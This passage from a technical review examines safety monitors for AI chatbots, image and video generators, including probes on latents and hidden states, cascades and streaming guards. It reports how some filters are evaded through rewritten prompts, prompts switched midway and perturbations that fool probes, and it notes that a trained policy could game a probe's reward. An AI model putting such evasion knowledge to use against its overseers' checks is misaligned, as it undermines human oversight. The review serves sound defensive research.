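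This seems to have helped, but only partly. Google's selected probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, far below the rates that Wang and colleagues found, although the questions were different. It flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts, so a security topic still made a false alarm about ten times as likely. This weakness isn't specific to probes, because Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a larger gap, flagging 14.1% of the security questions and 0.3% of the ordinary prompts.

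Two other results suggest that a good text classifier handles such cases better. Anthropic's probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the company's separate classifiers did. Reflection AI tested its probe and three language-model monitors on 750 harmless cybersecurity requests, using its stricter thresholds, set for 1% false positives. The probe flagged 2.0% of the requests, while the language models flagged 0.1% to 0.3%. The probe also caught more of the harmful requests at those thresholds, but at equally low false positive rates, all three language models did better than the probe.

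A cascade can compensate for this weakness if its second stage has the understanding that the probe lacks. Wang and colleagues' models classified nearly all the malicious prompts correctly when asked directly, so a language model is a sensible choice for that stage. The language model can remove the probe's false alarms, but it can't catch harmful requests that the probe passes as safe, because it never receives them.

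Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05% shows that surface cues rarely cause ordinary users to be refused. It doesn't measure how many harmful requests are missed, because almost all traffic is harmless and even a probe that detected nothing would have a low refusal rate. Measuring misses requires labelled tests, and their results still vary widely between data sources. At its stricter thresholds, Reflection AI's probe caught 92% of harmful conversations from the company's synthetic data but 73% of those from real deployments, although it was trained on both.

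Developers could test more directly whether the production probe relies on surface cues. They could pair each harmful request with a harmless one in nearly the same words, as Wang and colleagues did, and measure how often the probe ranks the harmful one higher. A probe that detects only the phrasing would do so about half the time, which is no better than chance.

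## Detecting unsafe images while they are being generated

An image generator works on the whole picture at every step, so a monitor has to work from a picture that is still mostly noise, whereas a chatbot monitor can read each word as the model writes it. Researchers have tried reading several parts of the generator and report that a few steps are often enough to detect unsafe images. What the detectors recognise at that point is less clear, because some studies label the request, rather than the image, as safe or unsafe.

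### What the early steps contain

The prompt can shape the image from the first step of generation. In *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, Liu, Zhang and Long (2026) ran Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, for one step with the prompt "A girl is covered with blood in the bathroom", then switched to "A dog is on the grass" for the remaining steps. The finished image still contained blood, although the latent after one step looks like pure noise to a person. This is a single example, but their measurements support it. A detector reading the network at the first step had an AUROC above 0.7 on three datasets, and its performance peaked within the first ten steps.

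The picture itself takes longer to settle. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, estimated the finished image at intermediate steps and compared each estimate with the real result using CLIP, a model that turns images into vectors reflecting their content. The cosine similarity between the two vectors passed 0.90 with 15 steps left and 0.95 with ten left.

Unsafe content can also appear late in generation. Han and Lee started with a harmless prompt, switched to an unsafe version of it partway through, and added a small disturbance to the latent to make the result more unsafe. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced unsafe images in 60% of cases when the switch came after 15 of the 50 steps, and in 65% when it came after 35. A detector that makes its only decision at step 15 can't catch the later switch. However, this attack requires control of the sampling loop,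 and anyone with that control could probably turn the detector off.

### Where the detectors read

The text encoder's output takes the least computation to read. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Alibaba that averages this output over the prompt's tokens and grades the prompt's risk with a small neural network. Many newer generators use a language model with billions of parameters as their text encoder, so the network receives more informative vectors than a small separate filter could compute. Across five generators, the system wrongly flagged 3.8% to 6.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 8.0% and 13.1% for two separate text classifiers. Instead of refusing a risky prompt, the system can also edit its vectors so that the generator produces a safe image.

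A prompt classifier can't account for the random seed, which affects whether a given prompt produces an unsafe image. Liu and colleagues generated ten images per prompt and had a vision-language model label each one as safe or unsafe. On I2P, a collection of real users' prompts chosen because they tend to produce unsafe images, 83% of prompts gave at least one unsafe image, but only 32% of all the images were unsafe. So among the prompts that gave at least one unsafe image, an average of about 39% of the images were unsafe.

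**Predicted noise.** *Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced IGD, an early detector of this kind. It feeds the noise that Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicts at step 5 of 50 into a five-layer neural network. The researchers used an attack called Ring-A-Bell to rewrite sexual prompts from I2P to get past filters. In plots of the text encoder's output, the original and rewritten prompts formed separate groups, but in plots of the predicted noise they overlapped. A detector trained only on ordinary unsafe prompts should therefore also catch rewritten ones. IGD's accuracy was 91% on ordinary prompts and 94% on prompts from several attacks.

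IGD's harmless examples were captions of everyday photographs, so it may partly be distinguishing user prompts from captions by their style. It flagged about 90% of the I2P prompts in its test. Han and Lee found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced an unsafe image for only 41% of prompts sampled from the same collection. If both figures are right, more than half of the I2P prompts that IGD flagged would have produced a safe image.

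IGD's accuracy also fell from 91% at step 5 to 81% at step 15, then rose to 90% by step 50. The drop is odd if IGD detects the emerging picture, because the picture only gets clearer. Perhaps the predicted noise mostly reflects the prompt at first and the picture at the end, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

**Features of the denoising network.** Liu and colleagues' detector, Wukong, reads the U-Net at denoising step 10. It reuses the generator's cross-attention but replaces the prompt with seven words for kinds of unsafe content, such as "violence". It then gathers features from the positions in the picture that match each word, and a small trained network uses them to give a probability for each kind of content.

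The labels came from the finished images, so Wukong had to predict what a particular seed would produce. Its AUROC was 0.955 on the researchers' own dataset and 0.877 on I2P, compared with 0.783 and 0.818 for the best text filter. Detection took 1.9 seconds, while generating and checking a full image took over ten. Liu and colleagues did not compare Wukong's accuracy with that of an image filter.

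**An estimate of the clean latent.** A detector can also estimate the finished latent from the noisy one. Many newer generators use flow matching, in which training mixes a clean latent $z$ with noise $n$ along a straight line, and the network predicts the velocity $v$ from noise to picture:

$$z_t = t z + (1-t)\,n, \qquad v = z - n$$

Here $t$ rises from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the clean latent. Adding the rest of the journey to the current latent gives the estimate:

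$$\hat z = z_t + (1-t)\,v$$

Suppose one entry is 2 in the clean latent and −1 in the noise. At $t = 0.4$ the mixture is 0.2, the exact velocity is 3, and the estimate is $0.2 + 0.6 \times 3 = 2$. In practice, the network predicts something like an average over the pictures that fit the noisy latent, so early estimates are rough.

*InGuard* passes this estimate to an image classifier with 89 million parameters, adapted to take latents as input and trained on up to 50,000 examples. This classifier is closer to an ordinary image filter than to a linear probe. It runs at or just before the halfway point, so stopping a request there avoids 50% to 56% of the denoising steps. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points below that of a similar classifier run on finished images. *FlowGuard* takes a related approach by converting intermediate latents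 into rough images.

Li and colleagues' method, CSTI, uses the difference between activations with and without the prompt, and needs only a linear classifier.

| Detector | What it reads | When | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| *InGuard*, prompt stage | Output of the text encoder | Before denoising | Small neural network |
| IGD | Predicted noise | Step 5 of 50 | Five-layer neural network |
| Wukong | U-Net features | Step 10 | Attention and a small neural network |
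| *InGuard*, latent stage | Estimated clean latent | About halfway | Large image classifier |
| CSTI | Prompted minus unprompted activations | Steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50 | Logistic regression |

### How CSTI works

CSTI takes the activations $H$ of one middle layer from the two runs of classifier-free guidance and subtracts them:

$$D_t = H_t^{\text{prompt}} - H_t^{\text{no prompt}}$$

The result has one number for each channel at each of $n$ positions in the picture, where a channel is one of the features that the layer computes everywhere. CSTI reduces each channel $j$ to its mean and its root mean square (RMS) over the positions $u$:

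$$\mu_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_u D_{j,u}, \qquad \rho_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_u D_{j,u}^2}$$

The mean and the RMS capture different information. If the prompt changes a channel by 2, −2, 2 and −2 at four positions, the mean is 0 and the RMS is 2. If it changes the channel by 2 at all four, both are 2. Using only the mean, the first change would look like no change, and using only the RMS, the two changes would look the same. In the tests, the detection rate was 85.9% with the mean alone, 82.6% with the RMS alone and 94.5% with both.

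The remaining steps are:

1. Collect both statistics at steps 5, 10 and 15 and join them into one vector. A layer with 1,280 channels would give 7,680 numbers.
2. Standardise the numbers and reduce them to 128 principal components, each rescaled to the same variance.
3. Fit a logistic regression on 144 examples of the unsafe concept and 256 harmless ones. None of them are attack prompts.
4. Set the threshold on 200 other harmless prompts, using the ranking rule described earlier.
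5. Decide once, after step 15. Stop the request if the score is too high, and otherwise continue as if nothing had happened.

Each generator needs its own detector for each concept. A generator that runs without guidance produces no unprompted activations for CSTI to subtract, so CSTI would need a second run.

#### Results on five generators

Li and colleagues tested CSTI on six collections of prompts for nudity and two for violence, many of them written to evade filters. They compared it with three prompt filters and three detectors that work during generation. The table gives average detection rates at a 5% false positive rate, with nudity and violence weighted equally.

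| Generator | CSTI | IGD | Wukong | Best prompt filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 94.9% | 90.8% | 84.2% | 40.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 94.8% | 87.1% | 86.9% | 40.3% |
| SDXL | 94.8% | 83.8% | 80.0% | 42.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 92.4% | 75.9% | 77.6% | 42.8% |
| Z-Image | 95.8% | 79.8% | 76.2% | 41.2% |

CSTI had the highest detection rate in 37 of the 40 combinations of generator and collection. Its lowest rate was 78%, with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the attack prompts in MMA-Diffusion. Its lead was largest on the last two generators, which are transformers. Liu and colleagues designed Wukong for U-Nets and left transformers to future work, so part of that lead may come from adapting Wukong to transformers.

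A single reading at step 5 detected 88% of nudity prompts and 85% of violence prompts. The overall detection rate was 92.2% at step 15 alone and 94.5% with all three steps combined. The choice of layer mattered more than the choice of step. On SDXL, nudity detection rose from 74% at the earliest layer tested to 98% at the middle of the network. On Z-Image, violence detection rose from 42% at the first layer to 96% at layer 14. Logistic regression did better on average than three more flexible classifiers, including a small neural network, which is plausible with only 400 training examples.

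These detection rates are somewhat optimistic because Li and colleagues set each detector's threshold using the same 300 harmless prompts they tested it on. This makes the comparison between detectors fair, but an operator has to fix the threshold beforehand. When the researchers did this, with a 7.5% limit on false alarms, the combined detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of the test prompts, while detectors using only step 5, 10 or 15 flagged 15.9%, 13.5% and 10.4%.

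Rates this far above 7.5% suggest that the harmless prompts used for calibration differed from those in the test. The combined detector worked despite this difference, but it might not work as well if real users' requests differ from the test prompts.

The prompt filters are also a weak comparison because they were existing tools trained on other data, while Li and colleagues fitted CSTI to the concepts in the test. A fairer comparison would use a classifier fitted to the text encoder's output on the same 400 examples. It might perform nearly as well as CSTI, because the difference that CSTI detects mostly reflects the prompt.

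#### Time saved and harmless requests stopped

Stopping at step 15 cut the time for a request by 61% to 72%. On Z-Image, a stopped request took 23 seconds instead of 62. An operator saves this time only on requests that CSTI stops. Suppose one request in 100 is unsafe, and CSTI detects 94.5% of those at a 5% false positive rate. It would then stop about 5.9% of all requests, most of them harmless, and save roughly 4% of the total time.

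Harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones are harder to classify. Li and colleagues tested detectors on 1,600 such requests from the OVERT benchmark, after adapting the trainable detectors with 200 similar examples. CSTI wrongly flagged 5.3% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. IGD flagged about 16% on both models, and Wukong flagged 20% and 18%, respectively.

They do not report how many unsafe prompts the adapted detectors still caught. This matters because a detector can flag few of these prompts and still miss many unsafe ones. DAG, a detector that uses cross-attention maps, also flagged only about 8% of these prompts on both generators, but in the main comparison it caught just 49% of unsafe prompts on one generator and 60% on the other.

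### Unsafe requests and unsafe images

CSTI's labels describe the request, so a prompt can be labelled unsafe even if the resulting image is harmless. *InGuard*, from Alibaba, measured how often this happens by generating an image for every prompt in several common collections and having a vision-language model check the images for pornography. The table shows its results for Z-Image-Turbo beside CSTI's detection rates for nudity on the closely related Z-Image.

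| Prompt collection | Prompts that gave a pornographic image | Prompts that CSTI flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 50% | 99% |
| I2P | 16% | 96% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 11% | 93% |

The two studies used different versions of the generator, and nudity is a broader category than pornography. But if the rates are similar, almost nine in ten of the MMA-Diffusion prompts that CSTI stopped would not have produced a pornographic image. Many of these attacks target older generators and often fail on newer ones.

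An operator may still want to stop such requests, and Li and colleagues argue that even a failed attack can spoil the image. But their results show only that CSTI recognises what a prompt asks for, not that it can predict what the image will show. Its main competitors are therefore prompt classifiers, which need no denoising steps.

Researchers could test the stronger claim by generating several images from one prompt with different seeds, labelling each image, and checking whether the detector scores the unsafe ones higher. A detector that recognises only the request would do no better than chance on this test. Liu and colleagues' dataset would suit it, with ten labelled images for each of 7,640 prompts. Their evaluation used one seed per prompt, so Wukong's scores also mix differences between prompts with differences between seeds.

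### Auditing add-on weights without generating an image

People often adapt an open image generator by downloading a LoRA, a small file of extra weights that specialises it in a subject or style. Some LoRAs specialise it in child sexual abuse material. A platform that hosts LoRAs would normally test one by generating images with it. But *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a failed attempt to generate such material is illegal in the United States and several other jurisdictions, whatever the purpose. An auditor therefore needs evidence from inside the model.

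Their method adds the LoRA to the generator and runs it on random noise with no prompt designed to elicit anything. It records activations from the middle of the network at each of $T$ steps and never decodes the latent into an image. In its simplest form, it averages the activations $H$ over the steps and over $m$ samples of noise $\nu_i$:

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t(\nu_i)$$

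A linear classifier then uses $\Phi$ to predict what kind of pictures the LoRA was trained on. This works because a LoRA changes how the network denoises any input, so the network's response to plain noise can reflect what the LoRA specialises in.

A classifier that reads a LoRA's weights instead of its activations can rely on incidental differences in how LoRAs were trained. In a collection of SDXL LoRAs from the sharing site CivitAI, those for adult content tended to be larger and trained at higher learning rates. A classifier that used only the size of the weights in each layer did about as well as one that used the weights themselves. Anyone could defeat such a classifier by rescaling a LoRA. When the researchers rescaled every layer to the same size, the weight classifier's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.83, while the activation classifier's rose from 0.92 to 0.94.

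Suriyakumar and colleagues then tested the classifier on LoRAs specialised in child abuse material, which stayed with authorised organisations. There were 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev, a large transformer. The classifier flagged all of them. It wrongly flagged under 1% of ordinary LoRAs on the first two generators and 4.2% on FLUX.1-dev, where restrictions on handling the files limited the researchers to four noise samples.

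These samples are small, so catching 18 out of 18 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 85%, and catching 74 out of 74 with a rate as low as 96%. False positives would also be hard to resolve. If a platform screened 100,000 ordinary LoRAs, a 1% false positive rate would flag 1,000 of them, and its staff could not lawfully check these by generating images.

The method is designed to detect only LoRAs trained directly on the harmful material. It doesn't cover capabilities that appear when users combine several LoRAs. The researchers tested only one way of disguising a LoRA. They didn't optimise the noise for better detection, because this could push the model towards generating illegal images and might count as intent to generate them.

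### Using a probe as a training signal

Han and Lee use a probe to train a system that makes images safer. The probe is a small convolutional network that reads the estimated clean latent. They trained it to imitate a slower procedure that decodes the estimate into an image and runs two existing image checkers on that image.

The generator's weights stay frozen. A separate small network, the policy, looks at a summary of the current state every few steps and chooses a strength $a$ between 0 and 1. The system then changes the predicted noise $\epsilon$:

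$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon - \kappa\, a\, d$$

Here $\kappa$ is a constant, and $d$ is the part of the prompt's effect that matches the effect of a prompt for unsafe content. Reinforcement learning rewards the policy when the probe's score falls, and penalises strong interventions and large departures from the original course. The policy also gets a final reward for an image that is attractive, fits the prompt and passes the two full checkers.

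On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this cut the share of unsafe images from 41% to 21% for ordinary unsafe prompts and from 49% to 17% for attack prompts. Without the rewards at intermediate steps, the shares fell only to 31% and 29%, so the probe accounted for about half of the first reduction and just over a third of the second.

Training risks teaching the policy to lower the probe's score without making the picture safer. The policy gets the same reward whether the unsafe content disappears or the latent moves to a region where the probe is inaccurate. With a linear probe, for example, shifting the latent slightly against the probe's direction lowers the score even if the picture barely changes.

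Han and Lee found little sign of this. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.96 on ordinary images to 0.94 on images steered by the trained policy, and its miss rate rose from 4% to 6%. They also evaluated the images with Q16, an image checker not used in training.

But the probe has blind spots. When the researchers searched for disturbances to the latent that would defeat the probe and policy together, the AUROC fell to 0.83 and the miss rate rose to 17%. The policy may not have exploited these blind spots because it controls only one number at a time, along a direction it can't choose. Training all of a generator's weights against the same probe would offer many more ways to exploit them, so the result with the policy isn't evidence that such training would be safe.

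In *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar (2026) train sparse logistic regressions, in which most weights are zero, to detect unsafe content from the attention maps of FLUX.1-dev. At each step of generation, they adjust the maps by gradient descent to lower these classifiers' scores, while keeping the maps close to a safe reference. They measure safety with separate image checkers, which is essential because the adjustments could lower the classifiers' scores and still leave the image unsafe.

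## Detecting unsafe video before the frames are shown

Video takes much longer to generate than a single image, so stopping an unsafe request early saves more time. *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation* (Pang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) measured about 85 seconds per clip for MagicTime, an open generator. A video can also be dangerous as a sequence even when each frame looks ordinary. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hand reaching toward a stove.

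Many video safety checks take a few frames and pass them to an image classifier. The safeguards suggested for *SANA-Streaming* (2026), a real-time video editor, sample frames from the beginning, middle and end. Such a check can easily miss a short passage. If it samples $k$ of $N$ frames, its chance of catching any of a harmful passage $d$ frames long is at most $kd/N$. For three frames sampled from 81 and a five-frame passage, the chance is at most 19%.

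Checking every frame closes this gap but can't detect harm that comes from the order of the frames. A checker that averages its frame scores, for example, gives a clip the same score however its frames are arranged. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves that any checker that ignores order accepts a harmful clip whenever it accepts a harmless shuffle of the same frames. In the paper's tests, ordinary prompts produced clips that passed frame-by-frame checks for 32.7% of the targeted harmful action sequences. About a third of these clips contained an unsafe frame that sampling had missed. In the rest, every frame passed. A detector that used frame order could tell these clips from shuffled versions with an AUROC of 0.74, which is better than chance but too low to rely on.

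Some generators also stream video, showing each piece as soon as it is ready. A filter can block a finished clip before anyone watches it, but it can't take back streamed frames that a viewer has already seen.

### Voting over the first denoising steps

Pang and colleagues built one of the first defences that works inside a video generator. They ran prompts collected from the websites 4chan and Lexica through MagicTime and asked 403 online participants to label 2,112 of the resulting videos. The final dataset has 937 unsafe videos. These labels describe the finished video, whereas CSTI's labels for images described the request. The largest category was "distorted or weird", with 590 videos, and many operators would not want to block a video just for being weird.

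The method, Latent Variable Defense, repeats three operations at each of the first $\eta$ denoising steps:

1. Use the predicted noise $\epsilon$ to estimate the finished latent from the current one:
$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$
2. Decode the estimate into a rough video.
3. Pass the rough video to a classifier trained for that step, which votes "safe" or "unsafe".

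The system stops the request if the share of "unsafe" votes reaches a limit $\lambda$. On MagicTime with three steps, stopping at a single "unsafe" vote caught 98% of unsafe videos but also stopped 66% of harmless ones. Requiring all three votes caught 91% of unsafe videos and stopped 10% of harmless ones.

| Generator | 5 steps, all votes: caught | 5 steps: harmless stopped | 20 steps, 60% of votes: caught | 20 steps: harmless stopped |
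|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagicTime | 87% | 5% | 99% | 2% |
| AnimateDiff | 85% | 3% | 95% | 12% |
| VideoCrafter | 75% | 7% | 94% | 13% |

The researchers chose the best $\lambda$ for each number of steps using the same videos they report results on, so these figures are slightly optimistic. With 20 steps, the detectors caught at least 91% of the unsafe videos from each version of SneakyPrompt, an attack that rewrites prompts to evade filters.

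Detection was less reliable when the user supplied an image instead of a text prompt. With 20 steps and the 60% rule, detection on AnimateDiff fell from 95% to 87%. When all 20 votes had to agree, it fell from 74% to 21%.

Pang and colleagues report a tenfold reduction in generation time from deciding after 5 of 50 steps, but this counts only the requests that the system stops. It also leaves out the time spent decoding and classifying five rough videos, which the system must do for every request. The classifiers are full video models, and each generator needs 250 of them, one per step for each of five categories. In practice, the method is an output filter that runs early, so it provides little evidence about whether a probe that needs little compute would work.

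### Classifying the latent of a finished clip

Khatri and Prabhu avoid the decoder by classifying the final latent. They cut 11,039 ten-second clips from adult videos and YouTube videos, turned them into CogVideoX latents and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. On the test clips, 98.6% of its flags were correct and it caught 96.0% of the adult clips, for an F1 score of 97.3%. It took about 5 milliseconds per clip.

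This result is good evidence that the latent contains the relevant information, but not that it is easy to extract. The classifier has 11.3 million parameters and combines 3D convolutions with a six-layer transformer. A smaller convolutional network with about 324,000 parameters reached only 83.9%, and the comparison did not include a linear probe.

The dataset is also less varied than the number of clips suggests, because the clips come from only 160 source videos. If a tenth of these videos went into the test set, it covers about 16. The paper states that no source video has clips in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. Yet the validation and test sets each contain 10% of the clips in each class, to within two clips, which is surprising when a source video supplies 69 clips on average. If the researchers in fact divided the data clip by clip, the classifier could have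 done well by recognising rooms and people from its training data.

Even with a clean division, videos from adult websites differ from YouTube videos in lighting, camera work and editing. A harder test would include harmless clips that resemble the adult ones, such as swimming, wrestling or medical footage.

The clips are real, but an operator would use the probe on generated video. Khatri and Prabhu acknowledge that latents from real and generated video may differ. Elsewhere they say that probes trained on latents generated from text lost almost no accuracy on latents generated from images or other videos, but they give no figures, and the claim conflicts with their account of the training data. The 97.3% therefore applies only to real clips, and the detection rate on generated ones is still unknown.

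The paper's speed comparison, 5 milliseconds against 3 to 5 seconds for SafeWatch, also needs some care. SafeWatch, an 8-billion-parameter model that checks finished videos, covers more kinds of harm, and its time was taken from its own paper. The conclusion claims better accuracy than a classifier of finished video, but the results don't include such a classifier's accuracy on these clips.

### A safety direction in nine video models

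Kundu and colleagues looked for safety information in the hidden states instead. Their method, REINS, finds a direction for each generator as follows:

1. Generate 500 videos from risky prompts, and use a safety classifier to label each video safe or unsafe.
2. At each layer, average a video's hidden states over all patches and over the first half of the denoising steps. This leaves one vector per video, with a few thousand entries.
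3. Use supervised principal component analysis to find the direction that depends most strongly on the labels.

For labels with only two values, the third step gives the familiar difference in means, scaled to length 1. The method also gives each layer a score for how much safety information it holds. With two labels, this works out to

$$2\left(\frac{n_{\text{safe}}\, n_{\text{unsafe}}}{N}\right)^2 \lVert \mu_{\text{safe}} - \mu_{\text{unsafe}} \rVert^2$$

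where $\mu_{\text{safe}}$ and $\mu_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the average vectors of the two classes, $n_{\text{safe}}$ and $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the numbers of videos in them, and $N$ is the total. The finding that safety information grows with depth rests on this score. It is plausible, because later layers have had more computation in which to combine the prompt and the noisy latent into a representation of the scene.

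But the score measures the distance between the two averages, regardless of how much the classes overlap. Suppose the averages are 1 unit apart at one layer, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. If all the activations are twice as large at a later layer, the score is four times as high, but a probe has an AUROC of 0.76 at both layers. Hidden states in transformers often grow with depth, so some of the rise in the score may come from larger activations. Measuring a probe's AUROC at each layer would show whether the classes also become easier to separate.

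#### Why steering worked best near the middle

REINS steers by adding the direction to every patch at one layer during the first half of the denoising steps. It then rescales each channel to its original size, because the addition alone can distort colours. The best layer was about halfway through the network, since late layers have too little computation after them and early ones have not yet formed the features the direction is meant to change.

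Pushing at late layers produced a safety rate of 100%, but only because the videos collapsed and the safety classifier labeled them safe. A safety rate therefore can't be interpreted without a measure of video quality.

At the chosen layers, steering raised the average share of safe videos from 51% to 74% on prompts from the SafeSora collection, and from 25% to 46% on the harder SafeWatch-Bench. It helped all nine models, though unevenly: CogVideoX-2B rose from 56% to 92% on SafeSora, while Wan2.2-TI2V-5B rose only from 3% to 18% on SafeWatch-Bench. Each model had its own direction, so these results show that the method works across these models, not that a single direction would work for all of them.

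On the model tested, a prompt filter raised the share of safe outputs from 52% to 67% for ordinary prompts and from 42% to 61% for attack prompts. The gain was slightly larger for attacks, so the paper's figures don't support its claim that the filter "collapses" on them. REINS did better on both kinds of prompt, reaching 72% and 79%.

Other researchers have used similar directions to change video models, so their results are not detection rates. Facchiano, Saravalle and colleagues (2025), in *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector*, computed a direction from five pairs of safe and unsafe prompts and wrote it into the weights of two generators, which cut unsafe videos by averages of 36.3% and 58.2%. Hong, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control*, adjust the steering during generation because fixed steering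 can be too strong and degrade the video.

#### Why the same method failed on noisy latents

Kundu and colleagues also applied supervised principal component analysis to the noisy latents of Wan2.1-1.3B, a small open generator. This time steering did not help. With steering, 49% of the videos were safe, compared with 52% without it, and quality was much worse. Weak steering had no visible effect, while strong steering turned the videos into noise or single-colour frames. The researchers conclude that noisy latents don't encode safety linearly.

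This does not necessarily contradict the success of the CogVideoX classifier, because the two experiments differ. The classifier read a latent after the last denoising step, when the noise was gone, while the steering used latents from the first half of denoising. The classifier also only had to read the latent, whereas steering has to change the scene while keeping the latent similar to those the network was trained on.

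The classifier could also use patterns that a linear method misses. Suppose unsafe content appears in two neighbouring entries as either (1, −1) or (−1, 1), equally often, and harmless content as (0, 0). Both classes average (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero, but a network that computes the absolute difference between the two entries separates the classes perfectly. The steering method also gave every position in the latent its own weight, so it could not treat the same object on the left and on the right alike, whereas a convolution applies the same weights at every position.

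Cao, Ding and colleagues compared hidden states and clean latents more directly by fitting linear probes to both in a generator derived from Wan2.1. The probe on hidden states separated harmful pieces of video from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.748 for the probe on summary statistics of the clean latents. So even a linear probe can read some safety information from clean latents, but it can read more from hidden states.

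### A guard for streamed video

Cao and colleagues built their guard for Self-Forcing, a generator that produces video in chunks. Each five-second stream has seven chunks, which decode to 81 frames. The generator takes only four denoising steps per chunk and releases the frames as soon as it has decoded them.

#### Exposure

A normal detection rate would treat an alarm in the last chunk as a success, even if the viewer had already watched everything before it. Cao and colleagues therefore measure exposure, the number of harmful frames that the viewer has seen:

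$$E = \sum_{t=\nu}^{\min(\tau-1,\,N)} h_t$$

Here $\nu$ is the first harmful chunk, $\tau$ is the chunk at which the guard stops the stream, $N$ is the number of chunks, and $h_t$ is the number of harmful frames in chunk $t$. If the guard never acts, $\tau = N + 1$. Suppose a video has 7 chunks, and every frame is harmful from chunk 3 onwards, with 12 frames in each of those chunks. The viewer sees 60 harmful frames without a guard, 24 if the guard stops the stream at chunk 5, and none if it stops the stream at chunk 3.

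#### How the guard decides

The guard reads the hidden states at block 10 of 30, during the last denoising step and before the decoder runs. It averages them over positions to get one vector per latent frame. A two-layer transformer with 2.4 million parameters then scores each chunk from its three vectors. Blocks 6 and 14 worked about as well as block 10.

If the score is below the threshold, the generator releases the chunk. Otherwise it holds the decoded chunk while a video language model, which can interpret a sequence of frames, makes the final decision. As in the cascades for chatbots, a false alarm from the lightweight first stage triggers a second check but doesn't interrupt the user.

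The threshold can be set using only harmless streams, by applying the ranking rule described earlier to the highest score in each stream. This limits how often harmless streams trigger a check, regardless of how many chunks they contain, but doesn't guarantee a limit on how many harmful frames a viewer sees. In one test with a 1% limit, 3.5% of harmless streams triggered a check.

For the main comparison, the researchers instead chose the threshold to allow about five checked frames per harmless stream. They set it on half the streams and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves.

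#### Results on 599 streams

The table covers 374 unsafe requests and 225 harmless ones.

| Defence | Harmful frames seen per unsafe request | Frames checked per harmless stream | Harmless streams stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 0 | 0% |
| Image classifiers, every frame | 9.36 | 80.3 | 1.3% |
| Guard alone | 6.61 | 0 | 4.4% |
| Video model on random chunks | 37.20 | 4.8 | 0.9% |
| Guard, then image classifiers | 8.26 | 5.1 | 1.3% |
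| Guard, then video model | 2.35 | 5.3 | 0.4% |
| Video model on every chunk | 0.91 | 80.1 | 1.8% |
| Text filter on the prompt | 0.00 | 0 | 0% |

Running the video model only when the guard calls it cuts the number of harmless frames it checks to a fifteenth and lets through just 1.44 additional harmful frames per unsafe request. The guard takes 1.8 milliseconds per chunk, and calls to the video model add an average of 0.14 seconds per harmless stream. An operator still has to keep the video model in memory, where it takes up more space than the generator.

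The comparison with random calls exaggerates the guard's advantage in one respect, because the two methods' budgets match only on harmless streams. On unsafe streams, the guard triggered checks on 21.7 frames per stream and the random method on only 4.3. When random calls checked 21.4 frames per unsafe stream, exposure fell from 37.20 to 7.69. If almost all traffic is harmless, the original comparison is still the relevant one for the total number of checks, because the extra checks on unsafe streams add little to it.

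The 2.35 was also a fairly lucky result. Retraining the same guard from three random starting points gave exposures between 3.17 and 4.36.

The guard's training included a term that rewarded it for noticing the order of frames, but versions trained without that term did just as well. Sensitivity to order seems to matter in the video model, since replacing it with image classifiers left almost six more harmful frames. But the video model and the labels both cover one chunk at a time, and each chunk lasts only three quarters of a second. The guard could therefore miss harm that becomes apparent only over several seconds, and its score would not reflect the miss.

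The same video model also helped to produce the labels, so they favour every defence that uses it. The ranking held when the researchers instead used labels from SafeWatch, whose training data and components were separate. Exposure was then 28.84 without a defence, 21.92 with random calls and 0.66 with the guard. It also held when 50 people judged 790 chunks. On the 70 complete streams in that sample, the viewer would have seen 48.6 frames after the harm began without a defence, 3.1 with the guard and 1.2 with the video model on every chunk.

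#### Requests that a text filter misses

The text filter has the best results in the table. It blocked 366 of the 374 unsafe requests and none of the harmless ones, and the eight it missed produced no harmful video. On this benchmark, an operator who could screen prompts would not need the guard. The filter works this well because every unsafe prompt names the harm requested, so the researchers built three further tests.

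- **Rewritten requests.** A language model rephrased the blocked prompts as neutral descriptions of what a camera would record. Within eight attempts, 154 of the 366 passed the filter.
- **Requests that never name the harm.** These include a woman stepping out of the shower and reaching for a towel that isn't there, and a butcher's shop in summer after three days without power. Others are ordinary requests in risky settings, such as an amateur boxing match. The filter blocked 21.8% of the 509 requests.
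- **Requests that change midway.** The prompt switches during the second or third chunk.

| Test | No guard | Guard, then video model | Image classifiers, two frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original unsafe requests | 46.25 | 2.35 | 12.10 |
| Rewritten requests | 14.93 | 2.59 | 4.85 |
| Harm never named | 7.91 | 3.26 | 2.08 |
| Request changes midway | 10.93 | 6.63 | 4.02 |

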